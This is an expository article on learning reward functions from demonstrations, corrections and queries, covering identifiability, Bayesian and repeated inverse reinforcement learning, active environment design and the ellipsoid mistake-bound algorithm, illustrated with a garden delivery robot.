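# Learning reward functions from corrections and queries: repeated, active and preference-based inverse reinforcement learning

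## What is the learner trying to find out, and why is one demonstration not enough?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out a reward function, a rule that scores situations, from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and a machine searches for behaviour that collects a high total score. In IRL, the machine starts from the behaviour of someone who already acts well and has to find scores that would explain it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng gave it its first machine-learning treatment two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question back to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by watching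 a controller that minimises it.

People find it hard to write down their own reward functions. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, the kerb, pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently but did not believe they could specify these weights. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the robot behaves as intended. A machine that has to act for a person (from here on, the learner) therefore needs another way to find out what the person wants. It can watch the person, ask questions, or take corrections when it goes wrong.

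### Policies, values and the share of time in each state

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At every step the world is in one of a finite number of states, the learner picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Later rewards count for less. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. The value of a policy is the average discounted total reward it earns, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

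Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write value in a form that makes the rest much easier. Take a policy and a state s, and add up the discounted probabilities of being in s at each step. Multiply by 1 − γ, so that the figures for all the states sum to one. The result, η(s), is the policy's state occupancy, meaning the discounted share of its time that it spends in s. Then

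value = Σ r(s) · η(s), summed over all states s,

which is the dot product of reward and occupancy. (The factor 1 − γ rescales every policy's value alike and does not affect which is best.) The environment and the policy settle the occupancy. The person's wishes enter only through r.

Suppose a robot stands at a garden gate with a parcel. It can cross the lawn, which takes one step on the grass, and then stay on the porch. Or it can go round, which takes two steps on the path before it reaches the porch. With γ = 0.9, the first step has weight 0.1, the second 0.09, and so on. Crossing has an occupancy of 0.1 on the lawn and 0.9 on the porch; going round has 0.19 on the path and 0.81 on the porch. If the rewards are 1 for the porch, 0 for the path and −5 for the lawn, crossing has value −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4 and going round has value 0.81, so the robot should go round. The advantage of crossing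 is 0.1 · r(lawn) + 0.09, which is negative for any lawn reward below −0.9. Someone watching the robot take the path therefore could not tell whether the lawn's reward was −1 or −1,000.

### Two numbers and a lawn

In a simpler version of the garden example, crossing the lawn saves m minutes on a given delivery. The robot knows m, which changes from one delivery to the next. The person dislikes wheel tracks in the grass and considers each crossing as bad as a delay of θ minutes. The net benefit of crossing rather than going round is m − θ, so the robot should cross when m is larger than θ. The true value of θ is 11.5, but at the start the robot knows only that it lies between 0 and 16.

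This matches how Amin and colleagues structure a task. The environment has a known reward, and the person adds a hidden reward that stays the same in every task. Here m belongs to the task and θ to the person.

Now the robot watches the person make one delivery where the quicker route would save 8 minutes. The person goes round instead. If the person acts optimally, θ is at least 8, but the robot learns nothing more. Values of 9, 11.5 and 16 fit equally well. Repeating this delivery, even a hundred times, would produce the same walk and the same inequality. Other deliveries would have narrowed the range of θ by more or by less. Each row below starts afresh from the range 0 to 16.

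| Minutes saved (m) | What the person does | What follows | Width of the range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | goes round | θ ≥ 4 | 12 |
| 8 | goes round | θ ≥ 8 | 8 |
| 11 | goes round | θ ≥ 11 | 5 |
| 12 | crosses | θ ≤ 12 | 12 |
| 20 | crosses | nothing new | 16 |

### What one task leaves open

Larger problems behave the same way, with more inequalities. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem of Ng and Russell: a policy π is optimal for a reward vector R exactly when, for every action a,

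(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a are tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of following π from each state. Each row of the formula compares following the policy from one state with taking a once there and then returning to the policy. Once the learner has seen the whole policy, everything in the formula except R is known, so a complete demonstration gives a list of linear inequalities on the reward. The rewards that satisfy all of them form what *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) and other recent work call the feasible set, a region that almost always contains more than one reward.

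The set of reward functions consistent with a demonstration always includes R = 0, which satisfies every inequality in the formula. If all states are equally good, then all behaviour is optimal, so no demonstration can exclude a constant reward. Amin and Singh list this as the first of three causes of non-uniqueness. Another is that adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, never changes which behaviour is optimal. The most serious cause is that the person may never have faced a choice in the environment that would distinguish one candidate reward function from another.

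Amin and Singh illustrate this with a grid of squares and walls, where the demonstrator takes a shortest path to square x from every square. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps a second square, y, has a smaller one and the demonstrator passes through y whenever some shortest path to x allows it. The demonstrator's moves are the same in both cases, so someone has to move the walls to tell them apart. Amin and Singh also measured how inaccurate a reward inferred from a single maze can be. In simulated 10 × 10 mazes, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried a standard rule for picking one reward out of the feasible set on 100 random mazes with a range of tuning settings. Even the best combination, chosen with hindsight, misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 points, although the learner could see the demonstrator's whole policy.

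More data from the same environment does not solve this problem, as Cao and colleagues show by counting unknowns. They assume that the demonstrator randomises in a known way and that the learner sees the exact probability of every action, which is more informative than seeing only the best action. With n states and k actions there are n × k unknown rewards, one for each action in each state. The probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns free. A grid of 100 squares with four moves has 400 unknowns but only 300 equations. Without the other 100 equations, the learner cannot tell whether the demonstrator likes a place for its own sake or for where it leads.

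This ambiguity sometimes does not matter if the learner can simply copy the person. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is linear in features, r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists measurable properties of a state (a collision, being in the middle lane) and w holds the person's weights. This assumption is still standard, and Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) make it in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the lawn example, the features are minutes taken and number of crossings, with weights −1 and −θ. A policy's value is then w · μ, where μ is the policy's expected discounted total of each feature. If the learner finds a policy whose μ lies within ε of the person's, its value also lies within ε of the person's, for every w of length at most 1. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds such a policy, and they point out that it need not recover the true reward.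 Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a more general test, which is that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that has not been ruled out leads to the same result in the intended use.

A robot that has seen one delivery with m = 8 can copy it on every later delivery with m = 8, but it has nothing to copy when there are 10 minutes to save. The feasible values of θ then imply different actions, since the robot should cross if θ is 9 but not if θ is 11.5. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) describes a maze with three goal squares in which the demonstrator always heads for the nearest. However long a learner watches that maze, it will see only one goal. If a wall moves, the copied route may no longer reach a goal, whereas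 a learner that knew all three goals could plan a new route. This is the reason to learn rewards at all, and Ng and Russell's version of it, quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the reward is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy.

### When the person is not perfect

Inequalities are also brittle. Suppose the person, with θ = 11.5, is caught in the rain and crosses to save 8 minutes. The robot concludes that θ is at most 8, and the true value is gone for good. Most of the literature therefore puts a choice model in place of the inequality, an assumption about how likely each choice is given the reward. The commonest is the Boltzmann model. In the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a person who chooses from a set C picks option c with probability

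P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summed over all options c′ in C.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option and the earlier inequalities hold again. On the lawn, the probability of going round is 1 / (1 + exp(−β(θ − m))). With β = 1 and θ = 11.5, this is 97% when crossing would save 8 minutes, but only 62% when it would save 11. Worse mistakes are less likely under this model, which is much of its appeal. Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula by assuming only that the person settles, on average, for something within a fixed margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower β.

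With a choice model in hand the learner can use Bayes' theorem. It starts from a prior, a probability for each candidate reward, and after each observation multiplies it by the probability of that observation:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r).

Ramachandran and Amir built IRL on this rule in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). For behaviour that unfolds over many steps, they put the action's Q-value in the exponent, meaning the discounted total reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. If the robot starts with every θ from 0 to 16 equally likely and sees one walk round the lawn at m = 8, with β = 1, values below 8 are still possible, with a total probability of about 9%. A θ of 12 is then about 55 times as probable as a θ of 4, and the mean of θ is 11.8.

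The learner can act on that mean alone. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, because value is linear in reward, a learner minimises its expected loss by acting optimally for the average reward under its current beliefs. The robot should therefore cross when it can save more than 11.8 minutes. This figure is close to the true value of 11.5 only by luck, since the same walk would have led to 11.8 even if the true value had been 8.5. In larger problems nobody can compute the average exactly, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it with a random walk through the space of reward vectors. They tested this in simulated problems of 10 to 1,000 states, with demonstrators that had only partly learned the task or planned slightly short of the full horizon, and their estimates came substantially closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. They also show that this older algorithm is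 a special case of theirs, because it returns the most probable reward under a prior that favours values near zero when the demonstrator is optimal and the learner sees the whole policy. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the Boltzmann likelihood but replaces the random walk with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the learner's beliefs.

If two rewards make the observed behaviour equally probable, their relative odds stay where the prior put them, however long the learner watches. Repeated deliveries are therefore useless, except when the person's errors reveal something about the reward. At m = 8 and β = 1, a person with θ = 11.5 goes round 97.1% of the time, and a person with θ = 12.5 does so 98.9% of the time. A robot that watched enough deliveries could tell them apart by counting errors. But the error rate depends only on the product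 β(θ − m), so this works only if the robot already knows β.

### Who picks the task, and what comes back

A delivery with 11 minutes to save would have cut the robot's uncertainty to 5 minutes, and one with 20 would not have reduced it at all. How much the robot learns therefore depends heavily on who sets m. In some work the learner does. Amin and Singh at first let it design any environment, Villin and colleagues let it pick from a fixed list, and *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets it pick only the state from which the person starts. In other cases nobody chooses m, because deliveries come in as customers order. To cover the worst case, Amin and colleagues suppose that an adversary sends them. The person can also pick the moment, by stepping in when the robot heads for the grass.

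The frameworks also differ in what feedback the person gives. A full policy covers what the person would do in every state, including places the person never goes. Amin and colleagues consider this unrealistic, so they ask for state occupancy instead. A trajectory is a single route, such as one walk from the gate to the porch. A comparison is a choice between two routes that the learner shows. A partial fix corrects only part of the route, as when the person pushes the robot off the grass but doesn't show it the rest of the way.

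Jeon and colleagues fit all but the first of these into the Boltzmann formula by changing the set C. For a comparison, C holds two routes. For a demonstration, it holds every route the person could have taken, and for a shove, every shove the person could have given. A larger set supports a stronger inference because the person passed over more options, but the learner has to guess what was in the set and may guess wrong. Their example is a grid with a rug in place of the lawn. A comparison between two routes to the goal ruled out every reward function under which crossing the rug was good, but gave no information about the goal, since both routes ended there. A demonstration also ruled out those under which the goal was bad or dirtying the rug was good. A correction did almost as well as the demonstration, but every corrected route still ended at the goal, so the learner could not tell whether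 the goal was good.

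## What can the learner find out if it may choose every task?

A learner can find out the most when it chooses every task itself, including the layout of the world and the known reward for each place in it. Amin and colleagues prove that such a learner can find the person's reward function to any desired accuracy from a small number of demonstrations. The proof is short, and most of the debate about the result concerns its assumptions.

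### A hidden reward and a known one

In the repeated IRL problem, a learner acts for the same person in a series of tasks. Each task is a pair (E, R). The environment E consists of the states, actions and discount factor, which are the same in every task, and the starting and transition probabilities, which may change. R is a reward function specific to that task. The learner knows E and R but not θ*, the person's own reward function, which gives every state a number between −1 and 1 and stays the same in every task. The person behaves optimally for the sum θ* + R.

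Amin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. R might be a reward for parallel parking, which is easier to write down than θ*, which covers what makes driving good in general, such as courtesy towards pedestrians and other vehicles. A car that optimised only R might park successfully but block in the cars next to it. The person cannot tell the car what θ* is but can judge its behaviour and show it something better.

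The same split has since appeared in robotics. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) called the hidden part a common-sense reward and tried to learn it in simulated robot-arm tasks. In one experiment, the hidden part was a target speed for the arm. With a reward learned from demonstrations of one task, a newly trained robot reached 82% to 93% of the target speed on that task, but only 20% to 50% on four others. Learning from several tasks at once produced a reward that transferred better, though nobody had chosen those tasks for what they would reveal.

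Amin and colleagues study two versions of the problem. In the first, the learner chooses each task, watches the person do it, and tries to find θ* in as few demonstrations as possible. In the second, the tasks arrive in any order, perhaps chosen by an adversary, and the learner acts first. The person gives a demonstration only after the learner makes a mistake, meaning that its policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε. The learner tries to make few mistakes, whether or not it ever finds θ*.

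### Which differences between rewards matter

Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour, so no learner can discover them. Amin and colleagues call two reward functions θ and θ′ behaviourally equivalent if θ + R and θ′ + R have the same optimal policies in every task (E, R). They prove that this holds exactly when θ and θ′ differ by the same constant in every state.

One direction follows from writing a policy's value as the sum over states of reward times occupancy. The occupancies of any policy sum to one, so adding c to the reward of every state adds c · Σ η(s) = c to the value of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged.

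For the other direction, suppose that θ and θ′ do not differ by a constant. The learner can then separate them with a task in which R = −θ′. A person whose hidden reward is θ′ gets zero in every state, so every policy is optimal. A person whose hidden reward is θ gets θ(s) − θ′(s), which is lower in some state i than in some state j. The learner makes j impossible to leave and offers two actions in i, staying or moving to j. Staying is optimal for the person with θ′ but not for the person with θ, so the two rewards are not equivalent.

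The ambiguity of scale in ordinary IRL disappears here because R has fixed units. On the lawn, where m is in minutes, doubling θ changes what the person does. The known reward also makes it possible to exclude θ* = 0, which fits any behaviour when there is no R. A person with no hidden reward would maximise R, so anyone who does something else must have one.

Amin and colleagues remove the only remaining ambiguity, the constant, by fixing the hidden reward of a reference state, s_ref, at zero. Every other state's reward then measures how much better or worse that state is than s_ref.

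### Halving the range in every state

The learner uses the same environment in every task and changes only R. Nobody can leave the state s_ref, where R is always zero. Every other state has two actions, one for staying and one for moving to s_ref. The starting state is equally likely to be any state except s_ref. Someone who starts in s therefore chooses between staying forever, which is worth θ*(s) + R(s), and leaving, which is worth 0.

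The learner can read the person's choice from the occupancies. If s has zero occupancy, the person left at once, so θ*(s) is at most −R(s). If the occupancy is positive, the person stayed, so θ*(s) is at least −R(s). Because the learner sets R(s), it can compare θ*(s) with any number. It first tests 0, the midpoint of the range from −1 to 1, then discards the half the person's choice rules out and tests the midpoint of what remains.

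In the example below there are three states besides s_ref, called A, B and C, with hidden rewards of 0.3, −0.6 and 0.8.

| Task | R in A, B, C | What the person does in A, B, C | Range left for A | Range left for B | Range left for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | stays, leaves, stays | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | leaves, leaves, stays | 0 to 0.5 | −1 to −0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
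| 3 | −0.25, 0.75, −0.75 | stays, stays, stays | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75 to −0.5 | 0.75 to 1 |

After k tasks, each range has width 2/2ᵏ, and its midpoint lies within 1/2ᵏ of the true reward. For an error of at most ε in every state, the learner needs 1/2ᵏ ≤ ε, or k ≥ log₂(1/ε). Amin and colleagues state this theorem as O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, where the O leaves out constant factors. Seven demonstrations bring the error below 0.01, and ten bring it below 0.001.

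This count does not depend on the number of states, because each demonstration shows what the person does in every state and so answers a yes-or-no question about each one. With 1,000 states besides s_ref, the person has to supply 7,000 answers in seven demonstrations. If each demonstration were instead a single walk from a starting state chosen by the learner, it would answer one question, and the same search would take 7,000 walks. The number of tasks, which the theorem counts, is therefore a poor guide to how much work the person does.

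The lawn has only one unknown number, so the two counts agree there. The robot knows that θ lies between 0 and 16, and it can now arrange a delivery with any saving m. It starts with 8 minutes. The person, whose θ is 11.5, goes round, so θ is at least 8. The robot next tries 12, the midpoint of 8 and 16, and the person crosses, so θ is at most 12. The person goes round at 10 and again at 11, which leaves the range from 11 to 12. If the robot acts on the midpoint of that range, it can lose at most half a minute on any later delivery. Four answers can distinguish only 2⁴ = 16 cases, and there were 16 one-minute ranges at the start, so no plan with fewer deliveries could guarantee this precision. Narrowing the range to one second would take ten deliveries.

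### Changing only the environment

A year earlier, Amin and Singh had found a similar result for a learner that has no task reward and can change only where each action leads. Without R, rewards have no fixed unit, so reward functions that differ by a positive multiplier are equivalent again. Amin and Singh therefore rescale every reward function so that the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best has a reward of 1. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

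The learner first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament. It pairs up the states and lets the person, starting from either state in a pair, stay there or move to the other. The person's choice shows which of the two is better. All the pairs fit into one environment, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The learner finds the worst state in the same way.

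The learner then makes the best and worst states impossible to leave. In every other state s, the person can stay put or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The gamble is worth 1 − α on the rescaled rewards, so gambling shows that the reward of s is at most 1 − α, and staying shows that it is at least that much. The learner searches for the α at which the person switches, again by halving the possibilities, in all states at once. This takes O(log(d/ε)) experiments in total for d states. With 64 states and an error of at most 0.01, six experiments find the best state, six the worst, and six more the rewards of the rest. The number of experiments depends on the number of states only because the learner needs the tournament to find the two ends of the reward scale. A known task reward would have supplied that scale.

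The gambles also require the assumption that the person weighs probabilities correctly, which the later construction avoids. Health economists use almost the same procedure, called the standard gamble, to measure how people value states of health. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, found considerable loss aversion and probability weighting when they measured people's preferences over years of life. Correcting for these distortions, and for the way people value additional years, removed the significant differences between the standard gamble and a method that trades off length of life. A person who gives too much weight to a small chance of the worst state will refuse gambles that are worth taking, and the learner will then rate the other states too highly. The outcomes of the choices in the 2017 construction are certain, so this bias cannot arise there.

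### When the learner cannot build any world it likes

Amin and Singh acknowledge that it is "unrealistic" to imagine a learner with arbitrary influence over the person's environment. The second half of their paper gives the learner a fixed set of environments to choose from. After each observation, the learner keeps the set of rewards that are still possible. For each available environment, it calculates how much of that set's volume the least informative response would remove, and it chooses the environment where this guaranteed reduction is largest. Amin and Singh prove that n · ln(V/ε) such choices remove at least as much volume as the best plan of n choices can guarantee, minus ε, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume.

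They tested the method on their simulated mazes, where even the best single maze had left an error above 5. After 25 mazes chosen by an approximate version of this rule, the largest error on any square averaged 0.27. With the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random, it averaged 0.97, which is almost the entire value of a square worth 1. The learner that used the rule had reached that error after 16 mazes.

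Another restriction lets the learner set R but not the environment. If every route through the garden begins with the same step on gravel, all policies have the same occupancy there, and the learner cannot find out how the person feels about gravel, whatever R it chooses. Amin and colleagues score an environment by how much the occupancies of the available policies vary in the direction in which they vary least. If the score is zero, the learner may never be able to identify some part of θ*. If it is positive, they prove that some sequence of O(d² log(d/ε)) task rewards identifies θ*, where d is the number of unknown rewards, but with an error that grows as the score shrinks. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows a similar effect of layout by comparing two grids with the same features. Teaching in the first grid leaves an ambiguity that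 can cause failures in the second, while a reward taught in the second works in both.

Two environments can be enough to determine the reward if the learner knows the exact probability of every action. Cao and colleagues study this case, where one environment gives too few equations. A second environment adds as many equations again about the same reward, and they prove that two sufficiently different environments determine it up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows how to check whether two environments differ enough, by computing the rank of a matrix built from both sets of transition probabilities. The halving search needs more tasks for each extra digit of accuracy because an errorless person's choices show only which action is better. Exact probabilities also show how strongly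 the person prefers it, so in principle this method doesn't need more tasks to be more accurate.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that sometimes no number of environments is enough to recover the whole reward. Suppose the state includes the weather, which no action can affect. A person who likes sunshine gets the same amount of it under every policy, so this preference never changes what the person does. Amin and colleagues' learner avoids this problem only because it can build a world in which one action turns a rainy day into a sunny one. This matters little for a robot that will only work where nobody controls the weather, since the missing part of the reward could not affect its decisions either.

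### A person who sometimes errs

The halving search never returns to a range it has discarded. Suppose the person is distracted on the first delivery and crosses the lawn to save 8 minutes. The robot concludes that θ is at most 8 and next tries 4, 6 and 7. The person correctly goes around the lawn each time, and the robot estimates that θ is between 7 and 8. All four observations are consistent with this estimate, so the robot has no evidence that it is off by about four minutes.

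Errors like that one are rare under the Boltzmann model, but small errors are common, because most of the offers in the search are near the threshold, where the person finds the choice hardest. With β = 1, the person responds correctly to all four offers of 8, 12, 10 and 11 minutes only 31% of the time.

A learner can guard against wrong answers by repeating its tests. In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price (2023) work out almost exactly how many answers it needs when answers become less reliable near the threshold. Their algorithm gives each possible threshold a probability, tests near the median, updates the probabilities and repeats, with a final check on the candidates it has visited. If the learner will accept any offer at which the probability of crossing is within h of one half, the number of answers it needs is proportional to log n / h², where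 n is the number of possible thresholds. With 1,000 possible thresholds and h = 0.1, the main term in the formula is about 340 answers, compared with ten if the person never makes errors.

Learning the reward takes even more demonstrations if the person follows the Boltzmann model. An offer δ minutes away from θ changes the probability of crossing by only about βδ/4, so the number of demonstrations needed to find θ to within δ grows as 1/δ². Halving the error then takes four times as many demonstrations, rather than the one extra that is enough when the person makes no errors. The O(log(1/ε)) in the theorem therefore depends on the person never making a mistake. Villin and colleagues study a learner that picks from a fixed list of environments and sees noisy demonstrations, and they get a correspondingly slower guarantee, with the loss from acting on the learned reward falling roughly as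 1/n after n rounds.

### Watching or asking

Economists have long inferred people's preferences by asking well-chosen questions, a practice known as preference elicitation. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their construction uses similar techniques but say they work "purely by observing the human's behavior", without answers to queries. Amin and Singh make the same distinction, giving as an example of a query the question of whether the reward for some action in some state is at least b.

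In this construction, a demonstration is hard to tell apart from a query. When the person stays in s, the learner finds out that θ*(s) is at least −R(s), which is what a "yes" to such a query would have told it. The two differ in what the person has to be able to do. A demonstration requires only a choice between two options, and people may choose well without being able to put a number on either. But the person has to make that choice in an invented world, where the only options are to stay forever with a stated bonus or to leave. This is more like answering a questionnaire than like an everyday activity such as driving to work.

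Psychologists run the same search as a questionnaire. In *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel*, participants chose between a sum of money now and a larger sum later, such as €200 now or €400 in a month. The immediate sum started at half the delayed one, and each new offer was midway between the last one the participant had accepted and the last one they had rejected. Six choices were meant to bring the immediate sum close to the participant's point of indifference. In *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, smokers answered six hypothetical questions about delayed money, enough to distinguish 64 values, compared with 32 in an older five-question version.

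Amin had already described observed behaviour in terms of queries in *Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences* (Amin, Cummings and colleagues, 2014). The paper studies a merchant who sets prices for n goods and sees what a customer with a fixed budget buys. It treats each set of prices as a "price query", although the customer is only shopping. After O(n) queries, the merchant knows the relative value of every good to the customer, except for favourites that the customer would buy at any price. A merchant who has to accept prices set by others can still learn to predict the purchases, but the guarantee then allows O(n²) wrong predictions.

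## What can be guaranteed when the tasks arrive unchosen?

A learner that cannot choose its tasks may never find the person's reward function, but it can limit how often it gets a task badly wrong. Amin and colleagues prove this for the second version of repeated IRL. Their proof lets "nature", their term for whatever sends the tasks, choose the least helpful ones, so the guarantee holds for every sequence of tasks.

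In each round, the learner sees the task and proposes a policy. The policy's loss is the value of the optimal policy minus the value of the proposed one, both measured with the reward θ* + R. If the loss is at most ε, the person accepts the policy and the learner receives nothing more. Otherwise, the person shows the state occupancy of the optimal policy.

### Acting well without knowing θ

In the lawn example, let ε be one minute. As before, θ is 11.5, and the robot knows only that θ lies between 0 and 16. The robot acts on the midpoint, 8, so it crosses the lawn whenever that would save more than 8 minutes.

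Suppose that crossing would save 3 minutes on every delivery. The robot goes round, as the person would, so the person has no reason to demonstrate anything. After a thousand such deliveries, the robot can still only place θ between 0 and 16, but it has made no mistakes and will make none as long as the deliveries stay like this.

Then a delivery comes in on which crossing would save 9 minutes. The robot crosses, which leaves the person 11.5 − 9 = 2.5 minutes worse off, so this is a mistake. The person demonstrates going round. The robot discards every value of θ below 8 and moves its estimate to 12, the midpoint of what remains. Although its range for θ still runs from 8 to 16, it can make no further mistakes, because it disagrees with the person only about savings between 11.5 and 12 minutes, where going round leaves the person at most half a minute worse off.

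The robot could have concluded more. The person's route shows that θ is at least 9, and the objection shows that θ is above 10, because the loss, θ − 9, was more than one minute. But a narrower range does not always have a better midpoint. The midpoint of 10 and 16 is 13, and a robot with that estimate would go round when it could save 12.9 minutes, at a loss of 1.4. The algorithm of Amin and colleagues simply cuts the range at the current estimate, which is enough for their proof.

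### From policies to vectors

Since value is the dot product of reward and occupancy, the loss is

loss = (θ* + R) · (x* − x),

where x is the occupancy of the learner's policy and x* is that of the person's. Of the occupancy vectors that the environment allows, the learner has to pick the one with the largest dot product with θ* + R, without knowing θ*. Amin and colleagues call this a linear bandit problem. In a standard bandit problem the learner finds out how much reward it got, but here it finds out only whether its loss was above ε and, if so, what it should have done.

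The number of vectors to choose from can be huge: a grid of 100 squares with four moves has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, more than 10⁶⁰. But the guarantee depends only on d, the number of entries in each vector. The learner can also find the best policy for any reward by ordinary planning, without listing every policy. Since the reference state has a hidden reward of zero, d is one less than the number of states. If the reward is linear in features, d is the number of features, however many states there are.

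### The ellipsoid algorithm

With one unknown, the learner keeps a range of possible values and acts on its midpoint. With many unknowns, the rewards that fit all the demonstrations form a region with many flat faces, and its centre is hard to compute. The algorithm therefore keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, around this region.

1. Start with the box of hidden rewards whose entries all lie between −1 and 1. Find the smallest ellipsoid that contains the box, which is a ball of radius √d centred on zero.
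2. When a task arrives, treat the ellipsoid's centre c as if it were θ*, and choose the policy whose vector x gives the largest (c + R) · x. (The published pseudocode leaves out R at this step, but the proof requires it.)
3. If the person accepts the policy, leave the ellipsoid unchanged.
4. If the person objects and shows x*, keep only the half of the ellipsoid where (θ − c) · (x* − x) ≥ 0.
5. Find the smallest ellipsoid that contains this half, and use it for the next task.

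Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, extend the method to rewards that depend on a known context, and they give explicit formulas for the last step. Describe the ellipsoid as all θ with (θ − c)ᵀQ⁻¹(θ − c) ≤ 1, where Q is a matrix that sets its shape, and let v = x* − x. Then, for two or more unknowns,

new c = c + Qv / ((d + 1)√(vᵀQv)),

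new Q = d²/(d² − 1) · (Q − 2/(d + 1) · QvvᵀQ/(vᵀQv)).

Suppose the garden also has a flower bed, and the rewards for the lawn and the bed are both unknown. The path and the porch have a hidden reward of zero. The robot starts with a disc of radius 1.41 around the point (0, 0). It crosses the lawn, and the person objects and keeps to the path. The robot discards the half of the disc where the lawn's reward is positive. The smallest ellipse around the other half has its centre at −0.47 for the lawn and 0 for the bed.

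This ellipse has 77% of the disc's area, although the robot has just ruled out half of the disc. It again includes lawn rewards of up to 0.47, and its range of bed rewards has widened from ±1.41 to ±1.63. The algorithm uses the ellipse despite the extra area because one vector and one matrix are enough to describe it.

### Why the mistakes run out

When the learner makes a mistake, its loss (θ* + R) · v is greater than ε. The learner chose x because it was the best option for c + R, so (c + R) · v is at most zero. Subtracting one from the other removes the task reward:

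(θ* − c) · v > ε.

So θ* is always in the half that the learner keeps.

Each mistake also shrinks the ellipsoid. By a standard result from linear programming, the smallest ellipsoid containing half of another has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the original's volume, where d is the number of unknowns. This bound is about 85% with two unknowns and 99% with 50.

The volume cannot shrink forever, because the learner never removes a reward very close to θ*. Any θ it removes satisfies (θ − c) · v < 0, and subtracting this from the inequality above gives (θ* − θ) · v > ε. The occupancies in each of x and x* add up to at most 1, so the absolute values of the entries of v add up to at most 2. The dot product can then exceed ε only if θ differs from θ* by more than ε/2 in some entry. The learner therefore never removes a reward in the starting box that is within ε/2 of θ* in every entry. Even if θ*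 is at a corner of the box, these rewards include a ball of radius ε/4.

The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius √d and can never be smaller in volume than a ball of radius ε/4. The ratio of these two volumes is (4√d/ε)ᵈ. If M is the number of mistakes, then M/(2(d + 1)) is at most the natural logarithm of this ratio, and

M ≤ 2d(d + 1) · log(4√d/ε).

Amin and colleagues summarise this as O(d² log(d/ε)). With 50 unknowns and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 28,800 mistakes. Halving ε adds about 3,500, while doubling the number of unknowns instead raises the bound to about 121,000. The bound does not depend on how many tasks arrive.

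The formula's bound can be far too high. Rescaling the lawn's 16-minute range to run from −1 to 1 makes ε equal to 1/8, so the bound is 13 mistakes. But there can be at most three, because three halvings leave a range of 2 minutes, whose midpoint is within a minute of θ.

Amin and colleagues ran no experiments, and a NIPS 2017 reviewer said some empirical results would have improved the paper. Belogolovsky and colleagues later tested the algorithm on a simulated three-lane motorway. The right balance between speed, collisions and driving off the road depended on the context, as it would for an ambulance and a bus, and the learner had nine unknown numbers to estimate. The ellipsoid learner eventually performed as well as the expert, but two other learners, which improved their estimates in small steps, needed fewer demonstrations. They could reuse all the earlier demonstrations, whereas the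 ellipsoid learner used each one for a single cut.

### What an adversary can force

A learner that designs its own tasks needs O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, but no algorithm can match this when it doesn't choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues prove that for any learner, even a randomised one, tasks can be chosen that cause Ω(d log(1/ε)) mistakes on average, where Ω denotes a lower bound up to a constant factor.

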